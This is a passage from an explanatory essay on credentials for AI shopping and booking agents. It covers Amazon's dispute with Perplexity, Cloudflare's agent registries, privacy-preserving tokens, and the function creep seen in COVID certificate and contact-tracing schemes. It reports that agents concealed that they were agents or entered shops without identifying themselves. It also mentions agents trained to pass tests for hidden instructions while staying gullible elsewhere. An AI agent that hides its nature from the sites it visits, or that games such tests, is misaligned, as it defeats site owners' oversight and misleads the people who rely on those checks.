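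Browsers normally identify themselves to a site with a line of text called a user-agent string. Perplexity decided not to use one that would reveal that the Assistant was active. Amazon (2025) complained in a letter that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, but had then sent them in without telling Amazon. Amazon also said that some customers had trouble returning products because Perplexity had bought the products through accounts it managed itself.

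Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026).

The case depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges considered the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". On these facts, the person accessing Amazon's computers was the user, who has an Amazon account. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity. They found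 Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon argued that the Assistant might not pick the best price, but a customer who chose to use the Assistant might not blame Amazon for that.

On 10 September the court rejected Amazon's request to reconsider the ruling, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Shops keep more power after this ruling than the result suggests. The Ninth Circuit said that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, and it limited its decision to the facts before it. Those facts involve an agent on the shopper's own machine (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). An OpenAI Dot would contact Amazon from OpenAI's cloud, and a court might see that differently. The programmer who runs OpenClaw at home could therefore have a stronger legal position than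 a Dot user, even though she would find it harder to get a credential.

Amazon has since changed its approach. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity that relies on contract law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It had begun to block Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions they had agreed to.

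### Identifying agents and refusing them

Amazon demands that agents identify themselves and leave when a shop turns them away. A spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, which need a restaurant's agreement before they take orders for it. Amazon says Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent uses passwords from secure storage without seeing them.

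Some of Amazon's arguments support only requiring agents to identify themselves. Its advertisers pay for ads that people see, and Amazon told the court that it therefore has to build systems to detect agents and exclude them from its count of ad views, according to RetailWire. If agents identified themselves, Amazon could exclude them from the count and still let them shop.

Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to get rid of a competitor. Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025. By that November it was blocking software from Meta, Google, Perplexity and OpenAI, including the program that ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. An analyst quoted in Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) thought Amazon wanted to be "the front door" for shoppers and would fight for it. Three months later, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*,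 Amazon announced a partnership with OpenAI that included a $50 billion investment. The investment gives Amazon a financial interest in which agents succeed, though it doesn't prove that Amazon will favour OpenAI's.

A credential could settle the dispute over identifying agents but worsen the dispute over refusing them. The user-agent string that Perplexity left out would have let Amazon block the Assistant, and a signed credential would make such blocking more reliable. Agents that identified themselves honestly would then be the easiest to refuse, while an agent that posed as its user might get in. Developers therefore have a good reason not to identify their agents unless doing so gets the agents some access in return.

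Health certificates largely avoided this problem. A restaurant in Vienna had no stake in a vaccine manufacturer and lost money on every guest it turned away. At the border, EU law required a member state that accepted vaccination certificates from its own authorities to accept those of every other member state for the same vaccine on the same terms. No comparable law governs which agents a shop has to serve.

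### Cloudflare's list

A web infrastructure company such as Cloudflare can influence access to many sites at once. In 2025 Cloudflare began to recognise "signed agents", which sign their requests using Web Bot Auth. The operator first fills in a form, described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents*. Early partners included Goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, so agents on home machines can take part if somebody applies for them.

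The programme's current rules, in Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, require a bot or agent to identify itself honestly, for example with a signature. It must also behave well, which includes keeping to a reasonable rate of requests and not evading a site owner's wishes. These conditions are modest and don't require the agent to come from a large company.

Critics object more to who applies the conditions than to the conditions themselves. Balázs Nemethi, writing for Agent Community in August 2025, thought the signatures useful but called the programme "centralized and curated". An operator then had to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and have enough traffic. Cloudflare removed an agent from the list if its traffic went quiet and restored it when the traffic returned. This would suit Muse, but the Welsh travel agency might have too little traffic to qualify, or drop off the list every winter.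 Nemethi described the programme as quality control for Cloudflare's customers and gatekeeping for everyone else.

Ingram, in *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?*, raises a similar concern about an index of agents that one company approves. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* warns that large companies can arrange access to sites while startups and academic researchers lose it. That article is about crawlers, which collect web pages in bulk to train AI models. A shop has more to gain from an agent that buys something than from a crawler, but negotiating with thousands of sites would be just as hard for a small agent developer as for a small crawler operator.

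In October 2025, Cloudflare proposed a format for registries that partly answers the critics. Each registry is a list of web addresses where agents publish their keys. Anyone can create a registry, and each site can choose which ones to use. For example, a university could list research agents, or a disability charity could list agents that its members rely on. Amazon's cloud division worked with Cloudflare on the announcement, and companies including Shopify had already adopted the underlying signatures, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

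Open registries let anyone publish a list, but no one has to use it. A small shop will probably keep whatever list its provider has switched on by default, just as most people keep their browser's default settings. The charity's list would help its members only if Cloudflare or a similar company included it in the default, so the decision would still rest with the same few companies.

### Remedies and their costs

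**Offering several ways to prove the same thing** would help agents without a known operator. An airline that wants evidence that somebody will pay for damage could accept a recognised operator, an insurance policy or a deposit from the programmer. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* describes another option that Cloudflare suggested in 2026, in which visitors prove "behavior without proving identity". A site might, for example, give a well-behaved visitor an anonymous token for another hundred requests. This would work for searching fares, but an airline paying a refund needs to know whom it is paying. Fraudsters will also look for the easiest option, so adding a weak one lowers the standard for all.

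The airline could also ask for less evidence from companies that make few bookings, because less can go wrong. A test of 300 clean runs costs roughly a tenth as much as one of 3,000, but it raises the upper bound on the failure rate from about 0.1% to about 1%. If the Welsh agency makes 500 bookings a year, a 1% rate would mean about five failures. A large operator that makes 5 million bookings a year could have 5,000 failures even at 0.1%. An airline could accept the smaller test from any company that stays under a cap on bookings, but it would have to check that a fraudster had not split one business into fifty small ones.

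**Mutual recognition** would help the traveller in Nairobi. The airline could accept any issuer that a recognised national body supervises, instead of judging every bank and laboratory in the world. The EU's experience suggests that countries won't adopt this on their own. Two thirds of the member states that answered a Commission survey in February 2022 said that without the EU scheme they would have considered a national certificate, which other countries might not have been able to read. But developers may take their agents to the most lenient laboratory that qualifies, just as the health certificate scheme was exposed to the least careful clinic.

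An issuer can afford to offer **free basic credentials** if it only has to record a key and confirm an email address or a company number. Sigstore already does something similar for software developers at no charge. Fraudsters could collect thousands of free credentials, so an airline should accept them only for things that are safe in bulk, such as searching for fares. Tests cost money to run, whatever the issuer charges. A government or a group of airlines could pay for small developers' tests, or publish the test pages so that developers can find faults before they pay for an official assessment. The official test would then need new pages, because an agent can learn to pass the published ones.

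An appeal is most useful to developers. Muse's users saw a notice that the agent was unauthorised, but a small developer in the same position would also need to know what to change and whom to ask. The person who decides the appeal shouldn't work for a company with a competing agent. A list keeper can explain only so much, because a detailed reason would also show a fraudster which check caught him. Appeals are also slow, so a traveller may win hers after she has already missed her flight.

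**A human channel**, such as a phone line or a desk, covers failures that nobody foresaw. Like the test on arrival that EU countries could offer travellers without a certificate, it delays people but doesn't turn them away. Airlines save money when customers use software, so they will be tempted to let the phone line get slower as agents become common. The channel also has to suit the people who need it. A man who uses an agent because he can't use the website can't fall back on the website, and a phone line won't help him if he can't speak clearly. The airline could let him name a relative to confirm bookings, or have its staff approve a booking that his agent has prepared.

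## Function creep: from one purpose to many

A person who can't get a credential for her agent loses little if only a few banks ask for one, but much more if newspapers, pharmacies and government offices start asking too. Critics call this expansion function creep. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, noted that hundreds of publications used the term every year but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defines it as a change in what a data-processing system properly does that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension, so people may not notice that the system now serves a different purpose.

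It can take three forms:

| Form | During the pandemic | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| More places demand the credential | Restaurants ask for a travel document | News sites ask for a credential designed for bank transfers |
| The data serve a new end | Police use a guest list kept for contact tracing | An insurer buys a pharmacy's record of agents' visits |
| The infrastructure outlives its reason | Keys and software stay in use after the emergency | A check introduced during a wave of fraud is never switched off |

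An extension made openly by law is different. If a parliament debates and approves a specific new use, people may still object, but they know what has changed and who is responsible.

As early as 2021, Imogen Parker of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, feared that health passes would spread to HIV status, mental health, smoking or policing (Humphreys, *Opening up with COVID-19 passes*, 2021). Data & Society's *Vaccine Passports are Poised to Serve Private Sector Interests* (2021) predicted that companies building American vaccine credentials would find other uses for the technology.

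### A travel document at the restaurant door

The EU's Regulation covered travel only. EU law neither required nor prohibited using the certificate at home, but a government needed a basis in national law that complied with data protection rules to do so. All 25 governments that answered the European Commission's survey in November 2022 had used it domestically (Bulgaria and Denmark did not reply). Besides events and restaurants, many required it at hotels, wellness centres and healthcare facilities. Fewer required it at workplaces, schools and universities or on public transport, which are harder to avoid than a concert.

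Governments dropped these requirements within months as the pandemic eased:

| 2022 | States requiring it for travel within the EU | States using it at home |
|---|---:|---:|
| March | 17 | 18 |
| May | 7 | 9 |
| August | 0 | 5 |

The last five were Austria, Cyprus, Germany, Italy and Spain, where only some regions still used it. They had kept it just for healthcare facilities and nursing homes.

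The Regulation was due to expire in June 2022, but the EU extended it by a year and told the Commission to report on whether anyone still needed it. When the Commission asked governments whether they expected to need certificates for travel within the EU after June 2023, 13 answered no, 12 answered maybe and none clearly answered yes. The Regulation lapsed on 30 June 2023.

Most of this was open extension, because each government had to find a legal basis for its own rules. But nobody at EU level decided that a travel document should become a pass for daily life. The EU's General Court dismissed a challenge to the Regulation, partly because any duty to show a certificate came from national law, so Ana Silva would have had to contest the restaurant rule in Austria. The uses that governments reported all concerned COVID-19, so on this evidence the certificate spread to more places without becoming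 the general health pass that Parker feared.

### The technology moves to the WHO

Before the Regulation lapsed, the Commission and member states were already considering other uses for the technology, such as authenticating electronic prescriptions or summaries of patients' records. The Commission added that no new use should restrict free movement.

In 2023 the World Health Organization adopted the EU system's infrastructure for its own network, described in WHO's *Global Digital Health Certification Network*. In 2024 slides published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the network is called a "phone book" of countries' public keys. At that time it served COVID-19 certificates, but WHO's *GDHCN Administrative and Operational Framework* (2023) already allowed for many sets of uses, each with its own rules.

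Those further uses have now begun. In March 2026 the WHO described a project in which countries start with a digital version of the yellow card, then add routine immunisation and the health records of mothers and children. The European Commission's *WHO and European Union launch collaboration* (2025) announced an agreement to expand the network in sub-Saharan Africa.

The infrastructure has outlasted its original purpose. The change was easy to notice, since the WHO announced it and countries join voluntarily. The WHO inherited a way to check signatures but no patient files, because the EU's gateway never held medical records. A mother benefits from being able to prove her child's vaccinations at a foreign clinic, but the risk lies in what others may ask her to prove. According to the ITU, people can share selected records from a digital wallet and keep the rest private, but that choice means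 little if a border officer or employer refuses to deal with anyone who withholds a record.

### Red codes for bank depositors

In April 2022 four small banks in China's Henan province stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. Depositors who set out for the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, to protest said their health codes turned from green to red, according to Reuters' *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). The codes determined who could enter public places, and red was supposed to mean someone had COVID-19 or had been in close contact with a case.

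Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reported that 1,317 depositors were given red codes, of whom 446 were already in Zhengzhou. The others were elsewhere in China and got red codes when they scanned Zhengzhou's code from home. A woman in Qingdao said that her local code turned red a week later, although she had not left the city.

The city's investigators found that two officials responsible for epidemic control had ordered the change without authorisation and that three others had carried it out. The city punished all five but did not explain how they had obtained the banks' customer lists. Henan already had rules on managing health codes (Cao, *Depositors seeing red in Henan as probe made into possible bank fraud*, 2022). About three weeks after the first case, more depositors found their codes red. Many said the codes turned green as soon as they phoned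 a city hotline (Sixth Tone, *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022).

### Police and contact-tracing data

Singapore's TraceTogether and Germany's Luca were contact-tracing tools, not certificates, but both are examples of function creep. TraceTogether recorded whom people had been near, and Luca recorded where they had been. Police then used the data for a purpose other than contact tracing.

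TraceTogether used Bluetooth to record which other users had been nearby, and kept the encrypted records on the user's phone or token for 25 days. The South China Morning Post reported that the authorities had encouraged people to join by stressing that the data would be used only for contact tracing. But on 4 January 2021, Tan said in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021) that police could obtain the data under the Criminal Procedure Code.

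The next day, Balakrishnan (2021), the minister in charge of the programme, said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier." The CPC (Criminal Procedure Code), an old law that let police demand almost any data, also applied to the new data, even though nobody had decided to extend the system.

Three days later the government admitted its error. MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021) promised a law limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious offence, and parliament passed it in February. The law openly authorised a second purpose but narrowed the power police already had. Shanmugam's *Written Reply to Parliamentary Question on Use of TraceTogether Data* (2022) reported that police had requested the data only once, for a murder in May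 2020.

The system outlasted the emergency. In early 2023 the government told people they could uninstall the app, but it kept their registration details in case a dangerous new variant appeared (gov.sg's *Exiting the Acute Phase of Pandemic*). By 1 February 2024 it had deleted those details as well and dismantled the servers, according to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The police will keep the data from the murder case indefinitely.

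Luca, a German COVID app, recorded when guests arrived at a restaurant and when they left. DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022) explains that the local health office and the restaurant both had to agree before a guest list could be decrypted. The company behind the app said it routinely refused police requests. In November 2021, police in Mainz who were investigating how a man was fatally injured outside a restaurant went to the health office instead. The office gave them the details of 21 guests, whom they contacted as possible witnesses.

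Federal law allowed the use of such data only for contact tracing. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings, and the authorities involved admitted that they had acted unlawfully, according to LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022). But the supervising prosecutor's office later concluded that the access had been lawful. The justice minister offered to give the office's reasons only in a confidential session, according to Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Sitzung des Rechtsausschusses des Landtags Rheinland-Pfalz am 24. März 2022* (2022). That office also approved three uses of paper guest lists because the suspected crimes were serious. It objected to a fourth, in which police had used a guest's contact slip to identify a man who had insulted a waitress.

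### Why the outcomes differed

Central records seem to matter most for function creep. If the Mainz restaurant had only checked certificates, police would have had no guest list to ask for, because the checking apps kept no records. Singapore's police could demand TraceTogether data, but they had to get it from one person's device at a time. Officials in Zhengzhou, by contrast, changed 1,317 people's health codes remotely.

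They could do so because the colour was a live status that an office could change, whereas an offline check of a signed certificate relies on what the holder carries. But any scheme that can cancel a credential gives somebody a similar power. The EU's shared revocation list gave no reasons, so outsiders could not have told a political cancellation from the correction of a clerical error.

de Miguel Beriain and Rueda (2022), in *Digital Covid Certificates as Immunity Passports*, argue that privacy is no good reason to oppose health certificates if the law settles who may request the data, for what purpose and under whose oversight. They recommend the EU's data protection law as a model. Mainz was under that law, and Henan had rules too. Legal limits did have some effect, since prosecutors dropped the waitress's case after deciding that they could not use the slip, but they worked mostly after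 the event.

An end date for collecting contact details removed both the data and the temptation to misuse it. By March 2022, German restaurants no longer had to collect these details and the state had cancelled its contract with Luca, so the justice minister saw little left to misuse.

Four cases are too few to separate these causes, particularly as China, Singapore and Germany have very different courts and newspapers. In Zhengzhou, one depositor's code turned green on the day the story drew heavy press coverage.

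### One agent at many websites

Suppose the traveller's assistant shows the same credential to an airline, a pharmacy, a newspaper and the office that pays her benefits. The airline knows her name because she has to fly under her own name. The newspaper sees only the assistant's public key, but if it compares records with the airline, it can match the key to her name and learn that she has been reading about bankruptcy.

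Function creep can happen without anyone planning it. A pharmacy may ask for a credential because of fraud, and a newspaper because bots copy its articles. Checking credentials costs a website almost nothing, unlike having waiters check health certificates, so its owner has little reason to stop. A provider such as Cloudflare could also spread the requirement to thousands of sites by changing a default setting.

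The credential doesn't need a key or a name to identify her. Suppose an airline has 10 million customers. If 1 in 50 uses her bank, 1 in 20 lives in her city and 1 in 100 has the same assistant release, these three facts together fit about 100 people:

10,000,000 ÷ (50 × 20 × 100) = 100

One more fact that is true of 1 in 100 people could single her out. (The calculation assumes that the facts are unrelated, which they rarely are.)

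### Ways to keep visits apart

**A different identifier for each service** stops sites from matching keys. The assistant uses an unrelated key at each site, like the pseudonyms in personhood credentials. This doesn't help if its user gives two sites the same email address or pays both with the same card.

**Selective disclosure** lets her show part of a credential. The issuer adds a random number to each field, hashes each field separately and signs the list of hashes. To prove her city, her phone reveals only that field and its random number, and the site recalculates the hash. Without the random numbers, a site could work out her date of birth by hashing each of the roughly 36,500 dates in the past century. However, the issuer's signature is the same every time she shows it, so sites can use it to link her visits unless she has a fresh copy of the credential for each one.

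With a **zero-knowledge proof**, her phone can prove that it holds a valid signature from one of fifty accepted banks without revealing the signature or the bank. In a simple version, the site sends a series of random challenges. Someone without a signature could guess the right answer to each one half the time, so the chance of answering all 40 correctly is less than one in a trillion. The answers look random and reveal only that the claim is true.

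**Anonymous rate-limited tokens** prove even less, only that the visitor has not used up her allowance. The issuer has to sign a token without seeing it. As an example, using the toy signature scheme with the numbers 33, 3 and 7, suppose the token's hash is 4.

1. The phone picks a random number, 2, and raises it to the third power, which gives 8. It multiplies 4 by 8 and sends the issuer the result, 32.
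2. The issuer raises 32 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, which is also 32.
3. The phone divides 32 by its random number, 2, and gets 16.

That is the valid signature for 4, but the issuer has seen only 32. When a website receives the token, the issuer can't tell whom it signed for.

Apple has used similar tokens since 2022, but they depend on hardware that Apple controls. In June 2026, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and Shopify announced a more open proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains the design. A business that already has a relationship with the user, such as her VPN provider, gives her browser a few tokens. At a new site, the browser trades one for a credential with a hidden counter. The site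 can raise the counter after good behaviour or lower it after bad behaviour, without learning its value or recognising the user. The site can cut her off by refusing to return an updated credential.

An agent could carry its user's PACT credential and share her allowance, or the operator could vouch for its own agents. In *Securing Verifiable Credentials for a world of agentic AI*, Belshaw suggests combining the tokens with ordinary credentials. An employer could then check that an applicant's course certificate is genuine and that her agent isn't sending thousands of applications.

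This privacy makes careless issuers harder to catch. The site knows that one of the issuers it trusts vouched for a visitor, but not which one, so it has to give every newcomer only the access it would give someone vouched for by the least reliable issuer. Mozilla proposes that browsers split the issuer's identity into encrypted pieces, from which sites could calculate the total abuse that came through each issuer. Many details are unsettled, and Cloudflare says the IETF's work on anonymous credentials is also at an early stage.

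Several sites can share one counter, so that bad behaviour at one reduces a visitor's access to all of them. This is uncomfortably close to a red health code. The counter's operator has no names, so it could not pick out a bank's customers from a list as the Zhengzhou officials did, but it could still penalise everyone who visited a particular page. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects in its title to the concentration of trust. Mozilla concedes that shared counters could concentrate trust, but replies that each site can choose who runs its counter.

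None of these methods hides anything from the agent's operator. An OpenAI Dot runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could in principle record the user's purchases, reading and dealings with the government, even if no two websites could link these activities.

### Finding the person behind a harmful agent

Suppose an agent with a valid anonymous token searches for fares, finds a flaw in the airline's website and copies 50,000 passport numbers in a single visit, so the rate limit doesn't stop it. The airline can cut off the token but can't tell the police whose agent it was.

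People who want tracing can argue that without it the passengers have nobody to sue, and that a thief has little to fear if the worst penalty is a lost token. Balakrishnan made a similar argument for police access to TraceTogether data, saying it was unreasonable to put whole classes of data off limits when lives were at stake. Police can already demand bank and phone records, which also have privacy protections.

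Opponents can reply that a system able to identify the thief can identify anyone. Someone who expects her agent's visits to be traceable may avoid reading about an illness or a legal problem. Mainz is evidence that a strict limit can fail when police have a serious case and know the data exist. Tracing may also fail to identify thieves, because a careful thief would rent or steal a credential. The trail would then lead to the credential's owner, who may have rented it out for $20.

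One compromise is to include the principal's name in each credential in encrypted form. The airline can't read it, but a court can order the holders of the decryption key to do so. The key can be split among five bodies so that three must cooperate to decrypt a name, which prevents one corrupt official from doing it alone. But Luca also required two parties to agree, and that did not protect the 21 guests. A scheme for agents could at least publish how often the bodies decrypt names and notify each person afterwards, so that a change in practice would be visible.

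The airline can avoid much of the conflict by asking for a name only when it needs one. A ticket already has a passenger's name on it, and a refund goes to a known account, but a fare search needs neither a name nor an account. The passport thief is still a problem, but a human hacker doesn't show a credential today either. Police would have to look for him as they do now, through network addresses and the records of the company that ran the agent, and they might not find him if he ran it at home.

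The case for encrypted names is stronger for agents that can do serious harm without paying or being paid, for example by sending messages to thousands of strangers. Even then, the site could require an encrypted name for bulk messages and accept an anonymous token for a single enquiry.

### An end date for a permanent need

The EU certificate could lapse because the travel restrictions had ended. But banks will need to know whose money an agent is moving for as long as agents move money. A single end date for agent credentials therefore makes little sense, though parts of the system can still have one.

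Deleting data after a fixed period limits how much anyone can later obtain. If an airline deletes its records of fare searches after 25 days, the period TraceTogether used, anyone who obtains the records gets less than a month of history, even if the system has run for ten years. The airline has to keep payment records longer because customers dispute charges months later.

A legal requirement can expire too. A law that lets a benefits office demand proof of an agent's software might lapse after two years unless parliament renews it. To get it renewed, the office would have to show how much fraud the check had stopped and how many honest claimants it had turned away. The EU did something similar when it attached a report to its one-year extension. But renewal can become a formality, and an expiry date doesn't affect a newspaper that demands a credential no law requires.

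For private sites, the trust list could record what each credential may be used for and until when. A bank's signature might be valid only for payments, and only until December 2028. Extending it to news sites would require a new entry that anyone could see. A site could ignore the list and ask for the credential anyway, so governments that want to enforce the limit would have to make it law.

Ending a requirement doesn't remove the software behind it. Singapore removed its apps from the app stores and dismantled its servers, which it could do because they served only one purpose. An airline that stopped asking for credentials on fare searches would still run the same signature checks at checkout, and could turn them back on for searches in an afternoon.

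## Whether requiring credentials achieves its aim

An airline that can switch on a credential check in an afternoon still needs a reason to do it. There is little evidence yet on what such a check does to harmful requests from agents, so the case for it rests on an argument with five premises:

1. The institution lacks a fact that it needs.
2. A credential supplies that fact.
3. Most harmful agents will not have the credential.
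4. Most honest agents will have it.
5. No cheaper measure works as well.

### Where each premise is weak

An airline is paid before the plane leaves, so it has little need to know who or what booked the flight. Much of the web is like this, and a critic can say that a service should judge the request and ignore the sender. That works when a harmful request looks different from an honest one, or when the harm shows up at once. It fails for the $400 transfer, which looks the same to the bank whoever requests it. The first premise therefore holds only for some actions.

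The second premise often fails in a less obvious way, because the credential proves only something related to the fact the checker needs. A mandate shows what the traveller allowed, which may not be what she would have wanted. Defenders can reply that institutions routinely act on partial evidence, as a lender does with a credit history. The airline still has to identify the fact it needs to establish before it picks a credential, and no issuer can honestly certify that an agent is safe.

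Criminals can rent or steal credentials, which weakens the third premise, although the cost makes many small frauds unprofitable. That cost doesn't prevent accidental harm, because a well-known company's agent can hold every required credential and still make a harmful mistake. The institution would have let that agent in, but it could use the credential to identify whom to contact.

Some honest agents have no known operator or can't afford a test. One defence of the fourth premise is that people will get credentials once they need them, as they did with health certificates. That is plausible if the credential is free, but much less so if it requires an expensive test.

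Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the action and the alternatives. Before comparing the alternatives, we can look at what happened when governments required a credential.

### Health passes and vaccination

Researchers had to estimate what would have happened in countries such as France without a health pass. Mills and Ruettenauer (2021), in *The impact of mandatory COVID-19 certificates on vaccine uptake*, used a method called synthetic control. They compared each of six countries with a weighted average of about 20 countries that had not introduced certificates. They chose the weights so that the average resembled the real country in vaccinations, cases, restrictions, age structure and income before it introduced certificates. The estimated effect is the difference between the two afterwards.

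*The effect of COVID certificates on vaccine uptake* (Oliu-Barton, Pradelski and colleagues, 2022) estimated that effect by subtracting projected uptake without certificates from actual uptake. The projection used a model of how new products spread, in which an unvaccinated person's daily chance of getting vaccinated is a fixed amount plus an amount that grows with the share of people already vaccinated. With invented values of 0.5% and 2%, the chance on a day when half the population is vaccinated would be 0.5% + (2% × 0.5) = 1.5%.

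The first column of numbers below gives the final estimates from the six-country study, as reported in the University of Oxford's *COVID-19 certificates may boost vaccine uptake in countries with below average coverage* (2021). The other two columns are from Oliu-Barton's team and include 95% confidence intervals.

| Country | Extra doses per million people | Extra people with a first dose, as a share of the population | Deaths averted by the end of 2021 |
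|---|---:|---:|---:|
| France | 127,823 | 13.0% (9.7 to 14.9) | 3,979 (3,453 to 4,298) |
| Italy | 66,382 | 9.7% (5.4 to 12.3) | 1,331 (502 to 1,794) |
| Germany | No significant effect | 6.2% (2.6 to 6.9) | 1,133 (−312 to 1,358) |
| Israel | 243,151 | Not studied | Not studied |
| Switzerland | 64,952 | Not studied | Not studied |
| Denmark | No significant effect | Not studied | Not studied |

The columns are not directly comparable. The first covers 20 days before the rule to 40 days after it and counts doses, so one person can be counted twice. The second runs to the end of December and includes the effect of later extensions of the rule, such as requiring passes at workplaces.

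Some of the rise in uptake may have come from governments opening vaccination to younger people at about the same time as they introduced passes, so Mills and Ruettenauer compared the dates. In France, children aged 12 and over had been eligible since 15 June, well before the pass. In Italy, newly eligible teenagers may explain part of the rise in August, but not the jump among people in their twenties, who had been eligible for longer.

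The product-spread model has a different weakness. It assumes no outside shocks, but the Delta variant was spreading that summer. Oliu-Barton and colleagues checked their estimates with synthetic control and got consistent results up to the end of September. After that, too many countries had passes to leave a comparison group, so the estimates for later months depend on the model alone. They say their analysis can't establish causality. Another team they cite, using a third method, estimated the effect up to 31 October at 8 percentage points in France and 12.1 in Italy. That reverses the order of the two countries, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers.

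The direction of the effect is better supported. *The barriers, facilitators and association of vaccine certificates on COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a review, found that 12 of 16 studies linked certificates to higher uptake, although some of these measured what people said they would do, not doses given. *Effectiveness of COVID-19 Vaccination Mandates and Incentives in Europe*, which looked at eight countries, found that vaccinations rose after certificates in all the countries included. Orders to get vaccinated had mixed results, and in Austria vaccinations declined steadily afterward. The study didn't account for changes over time in how many doses people needed.

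### Health passes and infections

For both the deaths in the table and French hospitals, Oliu-Barton's team counted only the protection that vaccines gave to the people who got them, not any effect on transmission. The deaths are therefore not evidence that waiters kept infected people out of restaurants. At the end of 2021, France had 52.4 COVID-19 patients per million people in intensive care. The team estimates that without the pass it would have had 76.1, slightly above the 74.8 at which the government had announced its third lockdown.

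Evidence on infections is much weaker. Compared with the control countries, daily cases fell after the rule in France, Germany, Italy and Switzerland but rose in Israel and Denmark, according to the University of Oxford. The comparison is hard to interpret because many governments brought in passes when cases were already rising. *The impact of COVID-19 certification mandates on the number of cases*, a study of the United Kingdom, found that cases fell in every country except England. The study couldn't separate the effect of certificates from that of other measures at the time, and it suggests that Omicron may explain the English result. Even a clear fall in cases wouldn't show that the checks themselves reduced infections, since more vaccination would also have done so.

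The timing suggests that the pass had most of its effect before anyone was checked at the door. Vaccinations began to rise about 20 days before the rules took effect. Swiss uptake also suggests that people got vaccinated to enter the places they wanted to go. In July 2021, Switzerland required certificates only at nightclubs and events with more than 1,000 people, and uptake rose among people under 20 but hardly at all among older groups. In September it extended the rule to restaurants and leisure activities, and uptake also rose among people in their thirties and forties.

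### What a requirement might do to developers

A credential for agents could work the same way. If a group of banks announced that in a few months they would admit only agents with a recent test for hidden instructions, some developers would test their agents before the deadline, find faults and fix them. Every website those agents visit would benefit, including sites that never check credentials.

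The health passes raised vaccination most where many people could easily have been vaccinated but hadn't bothered. The six-country study found no significant effect in Germany, where uptake was already average or better, or in Denmark, where vaccine was scarce. Requiring a test for agents would similarly do little if developers had already fixed the fault, or if every laboratory had a six-month queue. Oliu-Barton and colleagues suspect that clear national announcements helped in France and Italy, whereas German rules differed between states and depended on local case numbers. Requirements for agents would be closer to the German rules if fifty airlines each set a different test.

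A vaccine protects people whatever their reason for getting it, but a developer who wants only the credential can train an agent to pass the test and leave it just as gullible on other pages. Even if the test used pages the agent had never seen, the incentive would influence only careless developers, because it gives fraudsters no reason to behave better.

### A million requests

The door check still matters for requests that do arrive, and its results depend on a few proportions. The following numbers are invented. An airline receives a million requests from agents, of which 1% are harmful. Credentials are held by 95% of the honest agents and 30% of the harmful ones, and each agent makes one request. The airline then refuses every agent without a credential:

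| | Requests | With a credential | Blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 940,500 | 49,500 |

The rule stops 70% of the harmful requests, and the harmful share of what gets through drops from 1% to about 0.3%. But it also turns away about seven honest requests for each harmful one. Changing one number at a time shows where the trouble comes from:

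| Change | Harmful blocked | Honest blocked | Honest blocked for each harmful one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 7,000 | 49,500 | 7.1 |
| No harmful agent has a credential | 10,000 | 49,500 | 5.0 |
| 99% of honest agents have one | 7,000 | 9,900 | 1.4 |
| 0.1% of requests are harmful | 700 | 49,950 | 71 |
| 10% of requests are harmful | 70,000 | 45,000 | 0.6 |

Even if issuers prevented all fraud, the ratio would barely improve. They could improve it far more by getting credentials to a larger share of honest agents, because honest agents send 99 times as many requests as malicious ones.

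The airline can choose which actions require a credential, even though it can't control how many of its visitors are harmful. If almost all fare searches are harmless and one refund claim in ten is false, requiring a credential is wasteful for searches but useful for refunds.

At the original proportions, the rule saves the airline money only if a harmful request costs it more than about seven times as much as a lost honest one (49,500 ÷ 7,000). If each refused booking loses $10 of profit, the average harmful request has to cost more than $71. Some refused customers will book for themselves, which lowers this threshold. If the announcement alone led developers to repair some of the agents behind those 10,000 harmful requests, neither table would show that benefit.

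### The false tip in Philadelphia

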